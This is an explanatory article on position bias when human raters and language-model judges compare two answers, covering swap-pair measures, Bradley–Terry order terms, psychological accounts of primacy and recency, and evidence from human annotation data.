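# Order effects when people and language models compare two answers

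## What is position bias in a pairwise comparison, and how is it measured?

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. The judge may be a person (a human rater) or a language model prompted or trained to judge (a model judge, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the field). Each answer appears in a slot, such as first or second, left or right, or top or bottom. Position bias is a systematic tendency to favor one slot regardless of which answer is in it. Favoring the first answer is called primacy, and favoring the last is called recency.

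Comparing answers in pairs became a standard way to evaluate chatbots because most of what people ask them is open-ended and has no reference answer. In Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user puts one question to two anonymous models, votes for the better response, and only then learns the models' names. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported about 30,000 votes from the site's first month. Because human votes are slow and expensive to collect, the researchers proposed using strong language models as judges instead. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The researchers also found that their model judges had position bias, and noted that human decision-making shows it too.

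The verdicts are used to rank model outputs, compile public leaderboards, and train reward models (Yagubyan, 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*). A reward model learns from labeled pairs to predict which answer a judge would prefer, and developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People may also come to rely on model verdicts when they supervise AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as a system's abilities outgrow those of its overseer. They therefore want AI systems to help human overseers ("amplified oversight"). If the AI helper or the person it helps chooses between two outputs partly by their order, the supervision will contain that error.

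### Random order and fixed order

The harm position bias does depends on how a study assigns the slots. If the order is random for every pair, each candidate (a model or person whose answers are being compared) gets the favored slot about half the time, so over many pairs the bias helps neither. But verdicts that follow the slot carry no information about the answers, so they still pull the better candidate's win rate toward 50%, and the study needs more comparisons to detect the same difference. Random order also doesn't correct any single verdict. This matters little for a leaderboard with thousands of votes, but more for a reward model, which learns from labels one pair at a time. Some studies instead use counterbalancing, in which each answer appears equally often in each slot, and many judge every pair in both orders and combine the two verdicts or scores (swap-and-average).

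If one candidate always appears in the same slot, position bias raises or lowers its win rate, and collecting more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. This commonly happens with a baseline, a reference model that every new model has to beat, when the evaluation script always shows it first. Test sets can have the same flaw. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs for testing reward models, has every correct answer in slot A, so a judge that always replied "A" would score 100%. They shuffled the order of the answers in each item before running their own tests.

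Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested how order affects a model judge, using 80 questions with answers from ChatGPT and from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. They instructed the judge to score both answers from 1 to 10 without letting the order affect its judgment, and ran every question in both orders. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and 82.5% (66 of the 80) when its answer came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, with Vicuna winning 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second.

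Vicuna was by most accounts the weaker of the two models. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna*, put it at about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, although that figure is rough because it came from GPT-4's ratings. Whichever model was better, win rates of 2.5% and 82.5% on the same answers cannot both describe their quality, and an evaluator who favored one model could have published whichever rate suited it. Both judges are long obsolete, and the figures don't measure the size of the bias in current models.

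### The outcomes of a swap pair

Seeing the bias in a single case requires a swap pair, in which the same judge compares the same two answers, X and Y, once in each order. Under forced choice, where the judge must name a winner, a swap pair has four possible outcomes. Allowing ties adds five more, which the table groups into three rows.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
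| first slot | second slot | X wins in both orders |
| second slot | first slot | Y wins in both orders |
| first slot | first slot | flip, toward the first slot |
| second slot | second slot | flip, toward the second slot |
| tie | tie | consistent tie |
| tie in one order, first slot in the other | (either way round) | one-sided tie, leaning first |
| tie in one order, second slot in the other | (either way round) | one-sided tie, leaning second |

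In each of the top two rows, the judge picks the same answer both times. It names a different slot the second time because the answers have swapped places. A judge that chooses "first" both times has picked a different answer each time.

A study can count one-sided ties, where a judge declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other, as agreement, as disagreement, or not at all, and the choice can greatly affect the measured bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had model judges compare summaries of news articles, first under forced choice and then with "Equal" as a permitted reply. For one judge, GPT-5-mini, with the article placed before the summaries, allowing "Equal" cut outright flips from 27.1% of swap pairs to 12.8%. But another 26.4% of pairs were now one-sided ties, so the share of pairs with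 some disagreement between the orders rose to 39.2%. They therefore count these outcomes separately. They also report how often the same summary wins in both orders, because a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless.

Sorting the outcomes can also distinguish between judges that name a winner about equally often. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a test with 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements, so a tie was the natural verdict. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, named a winner on practically every call. Llama chose the same slot in both orders on 58 of the 60 pairs, so swapping the order would expose nearly all of its verdicts as position bias. Qwen chose the same slot on 32 pairs and preferred the same answer in both orders on 27. Almost half of its unwarranted verdicts therefore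 had to do with something in the text, and swapping the order would not expose them.

### Flip rate, position consistency and net tilt

Three numbers summarize a set of swap pairs. Under forced choice, the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same slot both times and so prefers a different answer each time. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge reaches the same verdict on the answers in both orders. Under forced choice, it equals 100% minus the flip rate. If the judge may declare ties, it also includes pairs judged a tie in both orders. The net tilt is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot minus the share that go to the second.

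In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, one from X and one from Y, in both orders and must pick a winner each time. On 60 pairs it picks the same answer both times, choosing X's on 30 and Y's on 30. On another 30 pairs it picks the first slot both times, and on the remaining 10 it picks the second slot both times.

| Group | Swap pairs | Verdicts for first slot | Verdicts for second slot |
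|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First slot twice | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Second slot twice | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 80 |

The flip rate is 40% and position consistency is 60%. Of the 200 verdicts, 120 went to the first slot, so the first-slot share is 60% and the net tilt is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points.

The net tilt of 20 is also the difference between the 30% of pairs with the first slot chosen twice and the 10% with the second slot chosen twice. This is no accident of the numbers. A consistent pair always contributes one verdict to each slot, because its winner stands first in one order and second in the other. If f is the share of pairs with the first slot chosen twice, s the share with the second slot chosen twice, and c the consistent share, then the first slot receives f + c/2 of all verdicts and the second s + c/2. Subtract, and c disappears: the net tilt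 is f − s, while the flip rate is f + s. (With ties, a one-sided tie counts half in the net tilt, since only one of its two verdicts names a slot.)

X wins 60 of its 100 comparisons when shown first. These are the 30 pairs it wins in both orders and the 30 in which the first answer wins, whichever answer that is. X wins 40 when shown second. The same holds for Y. The two are evenly matched, but in a study that always showed Y first, Y would beat X by 60 to 40.

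The same arithmetic works on Wang and colleagues' figures. Vicuna won 2 questions from the first slot and 66 from the second, and ChatGPT's two verdicts conflicted on 66 questions. If no scores were tied, ChatGPT must have chosen the second slot in both orders on 65 questions, the first slot in both orders on one, and the same answer in both orders on the remaining 14. That is a flip rate of 82.5% and a net tilt of 80 points toward the second slot.

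Nearly all the flips there ran in one direction, but flips can also cancel out. If the invented judge's 40 flips had split 20 and 20, its flip rate would still be 40% but its net tilt would be zero. Such a judge is sensitive to order without favoring a slot, at least on average, and strictly speaking only the tilt measures position bias. Real data contain cases close to this. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with a weaker model, Alpaca-13B, Wang and colleagues found that Vicuna won 92.5% of the questions from either slot, though the verdict changed with the order on four of the 80. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, provides a clearer example. Two of its studies had similar flip rates, 8.8% and 8.5%. In one study the model leaned toward the second of two statements by about 0.036 on the probability scale, while in the other the lean was only 0.003. An average tilt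 of zero can also hide a lean toward the first slot on some kinds of question and toward the second on others, which is a reason to compute the tilt separately for each kind.

Published studies use other names and scales. Wang and colleagues' "conflict rate" is the share of pairs whose verdict changes at all when the order is swapped. Norman and colleagues report how far the first-slot share is from one half, which would be 0.10 for the invented judge. This measure is half the size of the net tilt and doesn't show which slot the judge favors.

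Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, introduced a measure they call preference fairness. They were dissatisfied with the existing ways of expressing a slot preference. Some researchers gave each kind of flip as a share of the flips alone, which in the example yields 75% for the first slot and 25% for the second. On that scale a judge that flips once in a thousand pairs looks totally one-sided. Others divided by all pairs, which Shi and colleagues thought too dependent on the size of the dataset. Preference fairness combines the two. One multiplies the number of second-slot flips by their share of all flips, subtracts the same product for the first slot, and rescales the result to run from −1 (the first slot every time) to 1 (the second slot every time). For the invented judge this gives

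10 × 0.25 − 30 × 0.75 = −20,

and since the extremes for 100 pairs are −100 and 100, the score is −0.2.

This is the net tilt with its sign reversed, as it always is under forced choice, because the product formula, (s² − f²)/(s + f), simplifies to s − f. So the new measure is the difference between the two flip rates, each taken over all pairs, which is one of the approaches it was meant to replace. With ties, the two measures differ because Shi and colleagues count a one-sided tie as heavily as a full flip.

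### A model with an order term

These measures describe a set of verdicts. To say how strong a slot's pull is apart from the answers that happened to be in it, one needs a statistical model, and the usual starting point is that of Bradley and Terry, from 1952. It assigns each competitor a strength and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two strengths. Sport has its own order effects, such as home advantage or White's first move in chess, and in 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the model to include them. For two answers it reads

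P(first wins) = σ(d + b).

Here d is the quality difference, the first answer's strength minus the second's; b is the order term, the advantage of being first; and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The judge leans toward the first slot if b is positive and the second if b is negative; if b is zero, only quality counts. Davidson and Beaver multiplied the first competitor's strength by a constant instead of adding to it. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), on software for fitting such models, notes that the multiplicative form is convenient because it becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale, as above.

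An answer that is better by d = 2 would win 88% of the time without any slot advantage. With b = 1, it wins 95% of the time from the first slot, σ(3), and 73% from the second, σ(1). In random order it wins 84% of the time on average, which is the pull toward 50% described earlier. The same b has a much larger effect when two answers are equally good, since each then wins 73% of the time from the first slot and 27% from the second. Even a constant order term therefore implies that the slot will decide fewer verdicts as the quality gap grows, where the quality gap is how much better one answer is than the other by some stated measure.

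Swap pairs give a simple estimate of b. Let d be X's advantage over Y. The odds that the first slot wins are e^(d+b) when X is first and e^(−d+b) when Y is first. Multiplying these odds gives the ratio of the chance that the first slot wins both times to the chance that the second slot wins both times. This ratio is e^(2b), which does not depend on d. In the invented example the ratio is 30 to 10, so e^(2b) = 3 and b is about 0.55. Such a judge would choose the first of two equally good answers 63% of the time. The overall first-slot share was only 60% because the answers in many pairs differed in quality, which reduced the effect of the slot. The estimate assumes that the two verdicts on a pair are independent of each other and that b is the same for every pair.

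Position bias may be impossible to estimate without swap pairs, in which the same two answers are judged in both orders. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit a separate order term for each model judge and work out when the data can distinguish it from answer quality. The comparisons must link all the answers, directly or through others, and must include at least one closed loop in which the orders don't cancel. The orders don't cancel if, going round the loop from answer to answer, the answer being left was in the first slot more often or less often than in the second. A swap pair is the shortest such loop, because the answer being left is in the same slot both times.

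If the baseline is always shown first and no other comparisons are made, the position bias b can't be separated from the baseline's strength. The only loops run from the baseline to a candidate and back, and their total is zero. In the formula, raising b by any amount and lowering the baseline's strength by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so more data won't help distinguish a strong baseline from a bias toward the first position. Comparing the candidates with each other as well, in any order, is enough to separate the two, provided the model is right.

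A single order effect may not fit every comparison. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticizes the standard extensions for assuming that the order effect is the same at every level of strength. The effect can also vary for the same model judge. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the same model leaned toward the second slot in one study and hardly at all in the other. An order term applies to a particular judge, task and prompt, and a value estimated in another setting may have the wrong sign.

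### Flips that come from noise

A judge that ignores both answers and tosses a fair coin has no position bias, yet its flip rate is 50%, higher than that of the invented judge. Over a swap pair, the coin gives first-first, first-second, second-first and second-second equally often, and two of those four are flips. Any judge whose verdicts vary from one call to the next will flip on some pairs even without position bias. Many model judges vary in this way because a language model usually picks its words partly at random.

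A flip rate therefore needs to be compared with how often the judge disagrees with itself when nothing changes. Let p be the chance that X wins from the first slot and q the chance that it wins from the second, and treat the calls as independent. A swap pair then flips with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two identical calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) in one order and 2q(1 − q) in the other, or p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) on average. The flip rate exceeds this average by (p − q)². If order makes no difference, p equals q and the two rates match, as they do for the coin. Any excess comes from order, but it understates the effect because the difference is squared. If changing slots shifts X's chance of winning by 20 points, the flip rate rises by only 4 points.

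Zarei and colleagues ran this check by sending the same prompts three times to each of four judges, for 300 swap pairs, with the summaries placed before the article. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its forced-choice verdicts between identical calls and flipped on 45% to 47% of swap pairs, so almost none of its flipping was noise. GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before it answers, flipped on 21% to 26% of pairs, but it also changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical calls, so repetition alone accounts for more than half of its flip rate. The remaining 6 to 11 percentage points still correspond to a typical shift of 24 to 33 points in a summary's chance of winning. In *JEV versus LLMs*, identical requests returned the same winner 98.6% of the time, so flip rates near 9% are well above the 1.4% disagreement from repetition.

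Noise affects the net tilt less, because random flips favor each slot about equally often. In the invented example, the 40 flips split 30 to 10. A judge with no slot preference would produce a split at least that uneven in about two of every thousand such studies. The 60 consistent pairs don't affect this test.

Shi and colleagues address the problem with a third measure, repetition stability. They give the judge the same prompt several times, take the share of its most frequent verdict, and average that share over all prompts. With the three repeats they used, a judge choosing between two options at random would score 0.75, because its verdicts would all match in a quarter of cases and split two to one in the rest. With two options and three repeats, the rate at which two identical calls disagree is twice the difference between the score and 1, so a score of 0.95 means 10% disagreement and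 0.85 means 30%. Shi and colleagues found that capable judges generally scored above 0.85, and concluded that the position bias they observed was not random variation. That is persuasive for the judges above 0.95, but at 0.85 random variation alone could account for a flip rate of 30%.

High stability is not evidence of fairness. Norman and colleagues observe that a judge that always picks slot A is perfectly repeatable and as biased as possible. They found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. It had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but the largest position bias of the 21 judges they examined, with a first-slot share 19 percentage points from 50%.

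Yagubyan uses "flip rate" to mean the share of repeated calls that departed from the majority verdict. Two model judges compared each pair of answers 50 times, with the order shuffled between calls, and the rate averaged 13.6%. Because the order varied between calls, this figure mixes noise with position bias and is not comparable with a flip rate from swap pairs.

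## Why do people favor the first or the second of two things they compare?

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), noticed that people who compare two equal stimuli one after the other often judge one of them to be greater. He called this the time-order error. The error is positive when people overestimate the first stimulus relative to the second, and negative when they underestimate it. When people judge which of two things is better, a positive error is called primacy and a negative one is called recency.

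In the simplest account of comparison, a person forms an impression of each item and subtracts one from the other. Two equal items would then seem equal in either order, so this account can't explain Fechner's error. The psychologist Åke Hellström developed an alternative, the sensation-weighting model, from experiments on loudness in the 1970s.

### Blending each item with a reference level

In this model, people don't compare the two impressions directly. They first blend each impression with a reference level, an internal sense of what is usual for items of that kind, which they form from earlier items and from the background. They then compare the two blends. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, also allow for a judgment bias, such as a habit of answering "first" when unsure. If both items share one reference level, the perceived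 difference is

D = k{[w₁x₁ + (1 − w₁)r] − [w₂x₂ + (1 − w₂)r]} + b.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the impressions of the first and second item, r is the reference level, w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two impressions, k sets the scale, and b is the judgment bias. If D is positive, the first item seems greater. For two equal items, with x₁ = x₂ = x, the formula reduces to

D = k(w₁ − w₂)(x − r) + b.

Apart from b, an order effect therefore requires unequal weights and items that differ from the reference level. When several seconds separate the items, the first usually gets the smaller weight. Hellström attributes this to the memory of the first item having faded or become noisy, so that the reference level fills in for what is missing. Using the reference level this way generally helps people tell items apart, much as "about average" is a sensible guess for something half forgotten.

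Suppose a person rates quality from 0 to 10, with a reference level of 5, weights of 0.6 for the first item and 0.9 for the second, k = 1 and no judgment bias.

| Quality of both items | First item after blending | Second item after blending | Perceived difference | Favored item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.8 | 7.7 | −0.9 | second |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | neither |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | +0.9 | first |

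Blending pulls the first item's rating further toward 5, which makes a good item look worse and a bad item look better. It can also hide a real difference. An item of quality 8 shown first ties with an item of quality 7 shown second, since both are rated 6.8. In the other order, the better item is rated 1.5 higher.

The order term in the Bradley–Terry model, like b here, adds a fixed advantage for one slot. Sensation weighting adds an advantage that changes with the quality of both items and reverses at the reference level, so opposite order effects on good and bad pairs can cancel out in the net effect.

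In a 1967 experiment by the psychologist S. D. Koh, listeners compared pairs of musical excerpts played six seconds apart. Similar listeners had already rated the excerpts for pleasantness. Koh's listeners preferred the second of two equally pleasant excerpts but the first of two equally unpleasant ones. Hellström's *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference* followed this up with two experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two color patterns (32 people) or two short jingles (30 people). In both, the second item influenced the choice more than the first, by a statistically significant margin. On average, participants also favored the second item, as the model predicts if most items were more attractive than the gray screen or the hum of the computer's fan, but this preference was not statistically significant in either experiment.

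Hellström suggests that the order of words in a question may work the same way, and reinterprets some German survey experiments on this basis. When tennis came before soccer in the question, 35% of students called tennis the more exciting sport; when soccer came first, 77% did. When female teachers came before male ones, 12% called male teachers more empathic; when male teachers came first, 55% did. The students thus favored the second sport but the first group of teachers, which fits the model if they thought well of sports and poorly of their teachers. However, Hellström made that assumption after the results were known. Alternatively, people asked to compare X with Y may think of X's features and check whether Y has them, so each order brings different features to mind.

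Hellström and colleagues found better evidence for the reference level by trying to shift it. They had students judge which of two short time intervals was longer. Some blocks of trials used a single standard duration, while others mixed two, which should shift the reference level for the first interval and therefore change the time-order error. The error changed as predicted. Their experiments also showed that the first item doesn't always get the smaller weight. With very short intervals, students noticed changes in the first interval more easily than changes in the second. Rival models can't produce this result because they blend only the first item with a reference. Every preference in the table reverses when the weights reverse.

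Researchers still disagree about how much of the time-order error is perception and how much is bias in answering. Under forced choice, people have to guess when unsure, and a habit of guessing "first" or "second" would look like an order effect. Hellström and colleagues cite older experiments as evidence against this explanation. The error hardly changed when experimenters varied the question, for example by asking whether the first stimulus was greater or less than the second instead of the reverse. Other researchers continue to attribute most of the error to biased guessing. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* argues that, for preferences too, choices alone can't show whether people value an item more because it came second or value both equally but compare them incorrectly. Letting people declare a tie should remove much of the effect of a guessing habit,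 but not a difference in how good the items seem.

### Gum, wine and the advantage of the first option

In Hellström's experiments the second item carried more weight, but some well-known studies of choice found that people favor the first. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) showed 123 people pairs of teams, salesmen and saleswomen, one option at a time for 30 seconds each, in random order. They then used an Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people associated each option with words meaning "better" or "worse". People associated the first option more readily with "better", but their stated preferences showed no order effect.

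In a second experiment, 207 adults at a Boston train station chose between two similar pieces of bubble gum, which the experimenter placed on a clipboard one after the other. Among people told to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those told to think about it. Carney and Banaji concluded that people favor the first option when they judge automatically, and that deliberation can override this preference. The evidence that deliberation can override it is weak, because they tested each group separately instead of comparing the two. The reported statistics imply about 113 people in the hurried group and 94 in the other, and with groups of that size an 11-point gap could easily be chance.

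They also considered whether coming first strengthens whatever reaction an option provokes, which would hurt an unattractive option. To check, they showed 31 people photographs of two men convicted of the same violent crimes. Participants more readily associated the first man with deserving parole, so the first option had an advantage even when both were bad. Sensation weighting with a smaller first weight predicts the same result for two bad options, but it conflicts with the experiments with salespeople and gum, where the options were neutral or pleasant.

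For *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences* (2009), Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave 142 people in Ontario two, three, four or five samples of wine and asked for their favorite. The tasters expected different wines made from the same grape, but each person's samples were all the same wine, so they didn't differ in quality. Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70% (22 people, judging by the reported test statistic) preferred the first. If both samples were equally likely to be chosen, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The first sample also did well in longer sequences. With four or five samples, the last did well too, but only among tasters who knew a lot about wine.

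Mantonakis and colleagues use a pairwise-competition model to explain both the first wine's advantage and the last wine's. The first wine starts as the favorite, and each later wine has to beat the current favorite. If a later wine wins 30% of these comparisons, the first of two wines is chosen 70% of the time. In a sequence of five, the first wine has to win four comparisons, so its chance is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chances for the other four are 10%, 15%, 21% and 30%. The last wine does best because nothing comes after it. To fit the data closely, the researchers also had to assume that later favorites were harder to beat. With two options there is only one comparison, so the mechanism that produces recency in long sequences can't produce it in a pair.

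Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned this account into equations and simulated it. They assume that a person keeps the current favorite with some probability regardless of quality, which they call choice inertia. The rest of the time, the newcomer wins with a probability equal to its share of the two options' combined quality. That share is one half for two identical wines, so a 30% success rate for the second wine implies that tasters kept the first regardless of quality 40% of the time. Without inertia, the simulations produced no primacy.

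Canic and Pachur suggest that experts should have less inertia because they can judge each new option better. That fits the long wine sequences, where only knowledgeable tasters favored the last sample. But it doesn't fit the sequences of two or three samples, where Mantonakis and colleagues found stronger primacy among the knowledgeable tasters, although the groups were small.

According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, people and monkeys choosing between two options offered in sequence typically favor the second, the opposite of the wine and gum results. In *Order matters*, Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020) had 92 people look through three to six foods, films or albums and pick a favorite. The option a person had previously rated highest was more likely to win if it appeared early. The researchers propose that people silently compare each new option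 with the best so far, and that each win slightly raises the winner's value. This account worked best when going back to earlier options was impossible or slow. A pair involves only one comparison, and the better option gains the same value whether it comes first or second, so this mechanism alone would produce no order effect.

Small differences in procedure may explain some of the conflict. In *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, Bhui (2022) showed people five abstract images at a time and asked for their favorite. Without distraction, 25% chose the first image, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. A letter task between the images cut this to 21%, perhaps because it kept people from rehearsing the early ones. In a second experiment, a ten-second distraction before the choice reduced the last image's share from 25% to 21%. Bhui notes that an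 earlier study by Li and Epley found only recency, and that its participants did filler tasks between items, while the wine tasters just waited. But the distractions didn't change memory for the images in the same pattern, so better recall of the first and last items can't fully explain the effects.

People also differ consistently in how much weight they give to recent evidence. In *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity* (Yoo, Bahg and colleagues, 2025), 38 people watched series of 30 pairs and continuously reported which side had been better on average. The pairs were grids of black and white squares in one task and snack foods in the other. In each task, 34 of the 38 gave more weight to recent pairs than to early ones, although they earned more for accurate averages. Those who leaned most toward recent evidence with the grids tended to do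 so with the foods too. Because participants were averaging many pairs rather than choosing between a first and a second item, the result bears more on how a reader judges one long answer, whose ending may count for more than its beginning.

### One after the other, or side by side

In all these experiments, people encountered the options one at a time. In *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Brightness Discrimination of Paired Visual Stimuli*, Patching, Englund and Hellström (2008) tested whether that matters by asking people which of two spots of light was brighter. One group of 40 people saw the spots one after the other, with gaps of 0.4 to 3.2 seconds, and another 40 saw them side by side at the same time.

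When the spots appeared one after the other, the second had more weight at every gap, and the difference was largest at the longest gap. The direction of the bias also changed with brightness, as sensation weighting predicts. At the longest gap, people called the first spot brighter about 53% of the time when both spots were dim, but about 43% of the time when both were bright. When the spots appeared together, the weights on the left and right spots did not differ reliably at any distance.

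Patching and colleagues concluded that there was no space-order effect, but they tested for unequal weights, and people could have a fixed preference for one side without them. When the spots were furthest apart, people chose the left one about 53% to 55% of the time at every brightness level. A later article, *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Discrimination of Brightness and Size* (2012), reports order effects that vary with the magnitude and separation of the stimuli, so presenting stimuli side by side may not always remove these effects.

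People can see two spots of light at once, but they have to read two answers one after the other, even when both are on the screen and they can look back. Surveys show that order can affect people's choices when they have to read through options that all stay in view. In 1984 the General Social Survey, a large American survey, showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. About a third of respondents saw the list in reverse order. "Has good manners" was chosen by 26% of respondents when it was first on the list and 10% when it was last. "Is honest" was chosen by 66% when it was third and 48% when it was eleventh. Respondents were not assigned to the two lists entirely at random, but the results generally showed clear primacy, meaning that people favored qualities listed earlier.

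One explanation is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. A respondent who reads down a list and stops thinking after finding a few good entries will favor those near the top. Early entries may also get more thought because readers still have them in mind when they reach the later ones. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the previous one, and the longest pause comes after the last option, so respondents have the most time to think about it. Surveys tend to find that people favor early options in lists they read (primacy) and late options in lists they hear (recency).

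### Long arguments

Persuasion researchers used texts longer than a list entry and closer in length to a chatbot's answer, and they also tested the effect of delays. In 1959 the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave students the two sides of a damages trial as two blocks of text, varying which side came first and where a week's delay fell. When students read both sides together and gave their opinion a week later, the first side had the advantage. The second side had it when students read the two sides a week apart and answered right after the second. There was little order effect with no delay, or with a delay in both places.

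Miller and Campbell explained these order effects by the way people forget, quickly at first and then more slowly. If people read the two sides a week apart and judge right after the second, they remember the second better, which favors it. If they read both sides together and judge a week later, they have forgotten about the same amount of each, so any lasting advantage of coming first can show.

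The belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in its full form in 1992, produces order effects without any forgetting. A person adjusts their current belief after each piece of evidence. As *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes it, a stronger belief loses more to negative evidence and gains less from positive evidence. In a simplified version with beliefs between 0 and 1, favorable evidence of strength p closes a fraction p of the distance to 1, and unfavorable evidence of strength n removes a fraction n of the belief.

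If favorable evidence closes a fraction p of the gap between a belief and 1, and unfavorable evidence lowers the belief by a fraction n, the order of the evidence changes the final belief. With p and n both 0.4, a belief that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.70 after favorable evidence and then falls to 0.42 after unfavorable evidence. In the other order, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. The same evidence leads to opposite conclusions, each in line with the evidence that came last. The gap between the two final beliefs is p × n, here 0.16, wherever the belief started. Stronger conflicting evidence should therefore produce more recency, and *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this result. Recency also persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

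Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that in short, simple tasks, people would show recency when they judge step by step and primacy when they judge only at the end. In complex tasks they predicted recency either way, reasoning that remembering everything is hard and people save effort by updating as they go.

*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) tested whether the order of evidence affects judgments of guilt, using a written criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defense. People who gave a judgment after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defense did. Those who judged only after reading each side as a whole showed no reliable order effect, although one had been predicted for complex tasks. In a second study, people judged the first side piece by piece and the second as a whole.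 Their final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defense last, a difference that could be chance. With under 50 people in each order, a small recency effect can't be ruled out. The effect may be weaker because people who take in the evidence as a whole fit it into a single story, where order matters less.

### Predictions for a rater reading two long answers

Someone rating two long answers usually reads one, then the other, and judges them immediately, with both still on the screen. Miller and Campbell's results suggest that order has little effect in that situation. A rater who takes a break between the answers should lean toward the second. If the rater rereads the answers, any effect that comes from fading memory should be weaker.

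The other accounts differ on which answer is favored, most clearly when both answers are good or both are poor. To apply the belief-adjustment model, we must also assume that a rater keeps a running opinion about which answer is better and treats each answer's strengths and flaws as evidence. The most recent evidence then counts for more, which favors the second answer when both are good and the first when both are poor.

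| Account | Two good answers | Two poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensation weighting, with less weight on the first | second | first |
| Belief adjustment, with a running opinion | second | first |
| Pairwise competition with inertia | first | first |
| Satisficing | first | little effect, since neither is acceptable |

Sensation weighting also implies that raters judge answers as good or poor relative to what they are used to. Unlike the other accounts, it predicts that the reference level will rise after a batch of excellent answers, so a rater who would have favored the second of two decent answers might now favor the first.

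The effects of a rater's speed and expertise are harder to interpret. Carney and Banaji's account and satisficing both imply more primacy in hurried raters. Expertise should reduce primacy if it lowers inertia, but the knowledgeable wine tasters showed more primacy with pairs of wines. To tell these accounts apart, a study of raters would have to report the net preference for the first or second answer separately for good and poor pairs.

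## Do human raters of AI answers show order effects, and how large are they?

Most evidence on order effects in people who compare AI answers comes from side checks in projects with other aims. Across five such data sets, the net tilt ranges from 5 percentage points toward the second answer to 72 points toward the first. This evidence is thin because only two of the five data sets include swap pairs, and none reports results separately for good and poor pairs, which would be needed to test the psychological accounts.

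### Paid annotators and a small lean toward the second answer

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes human preferences that researchers at NVIDIA collected to train reward models. Annotators hired through Scale AI read a prompt and two responses, scored each response for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. About 22% of tasks ended with no winner because the annotators disagreed.

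Across roughly 9,100 tasks, Response 2 won 41.6% and Response 1 won 36.5%, a 5.1-point advantage for the second position. With that many tasks, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of even 2 points.

The researchers offer two explanations. Annotators may have favored the response they read last, or stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. Without swap pairs, the data can't distinguish between them. Suppose the stronger response in each pair wins 70% of the time in either position. If it appeared second in 58% of tasks instead of 50%, that would produce the whole tilt toward Response 2 without any annotator bias.

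In the separate helpfulness ratings, Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The second responses may really have been better, but the same annotators gave these ratings with both responses in front of them, so an order effect could have influenced the ratings too.

Most of Response 2's 5.1-point lead comes from close calls. Annotators rated Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points. Among the stronger verdicts, Response 2 led by only 23.1% to 21.7%. Annotators who tended to settle near-ties in favor of the later response would produce this pattern. If much stronger models had often supplied Response 2, its lead among the stronger verdicts should have been larger. This is only weak evidence of annotator bias, because the same pattern would appear if the second response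 were more often marginally better.

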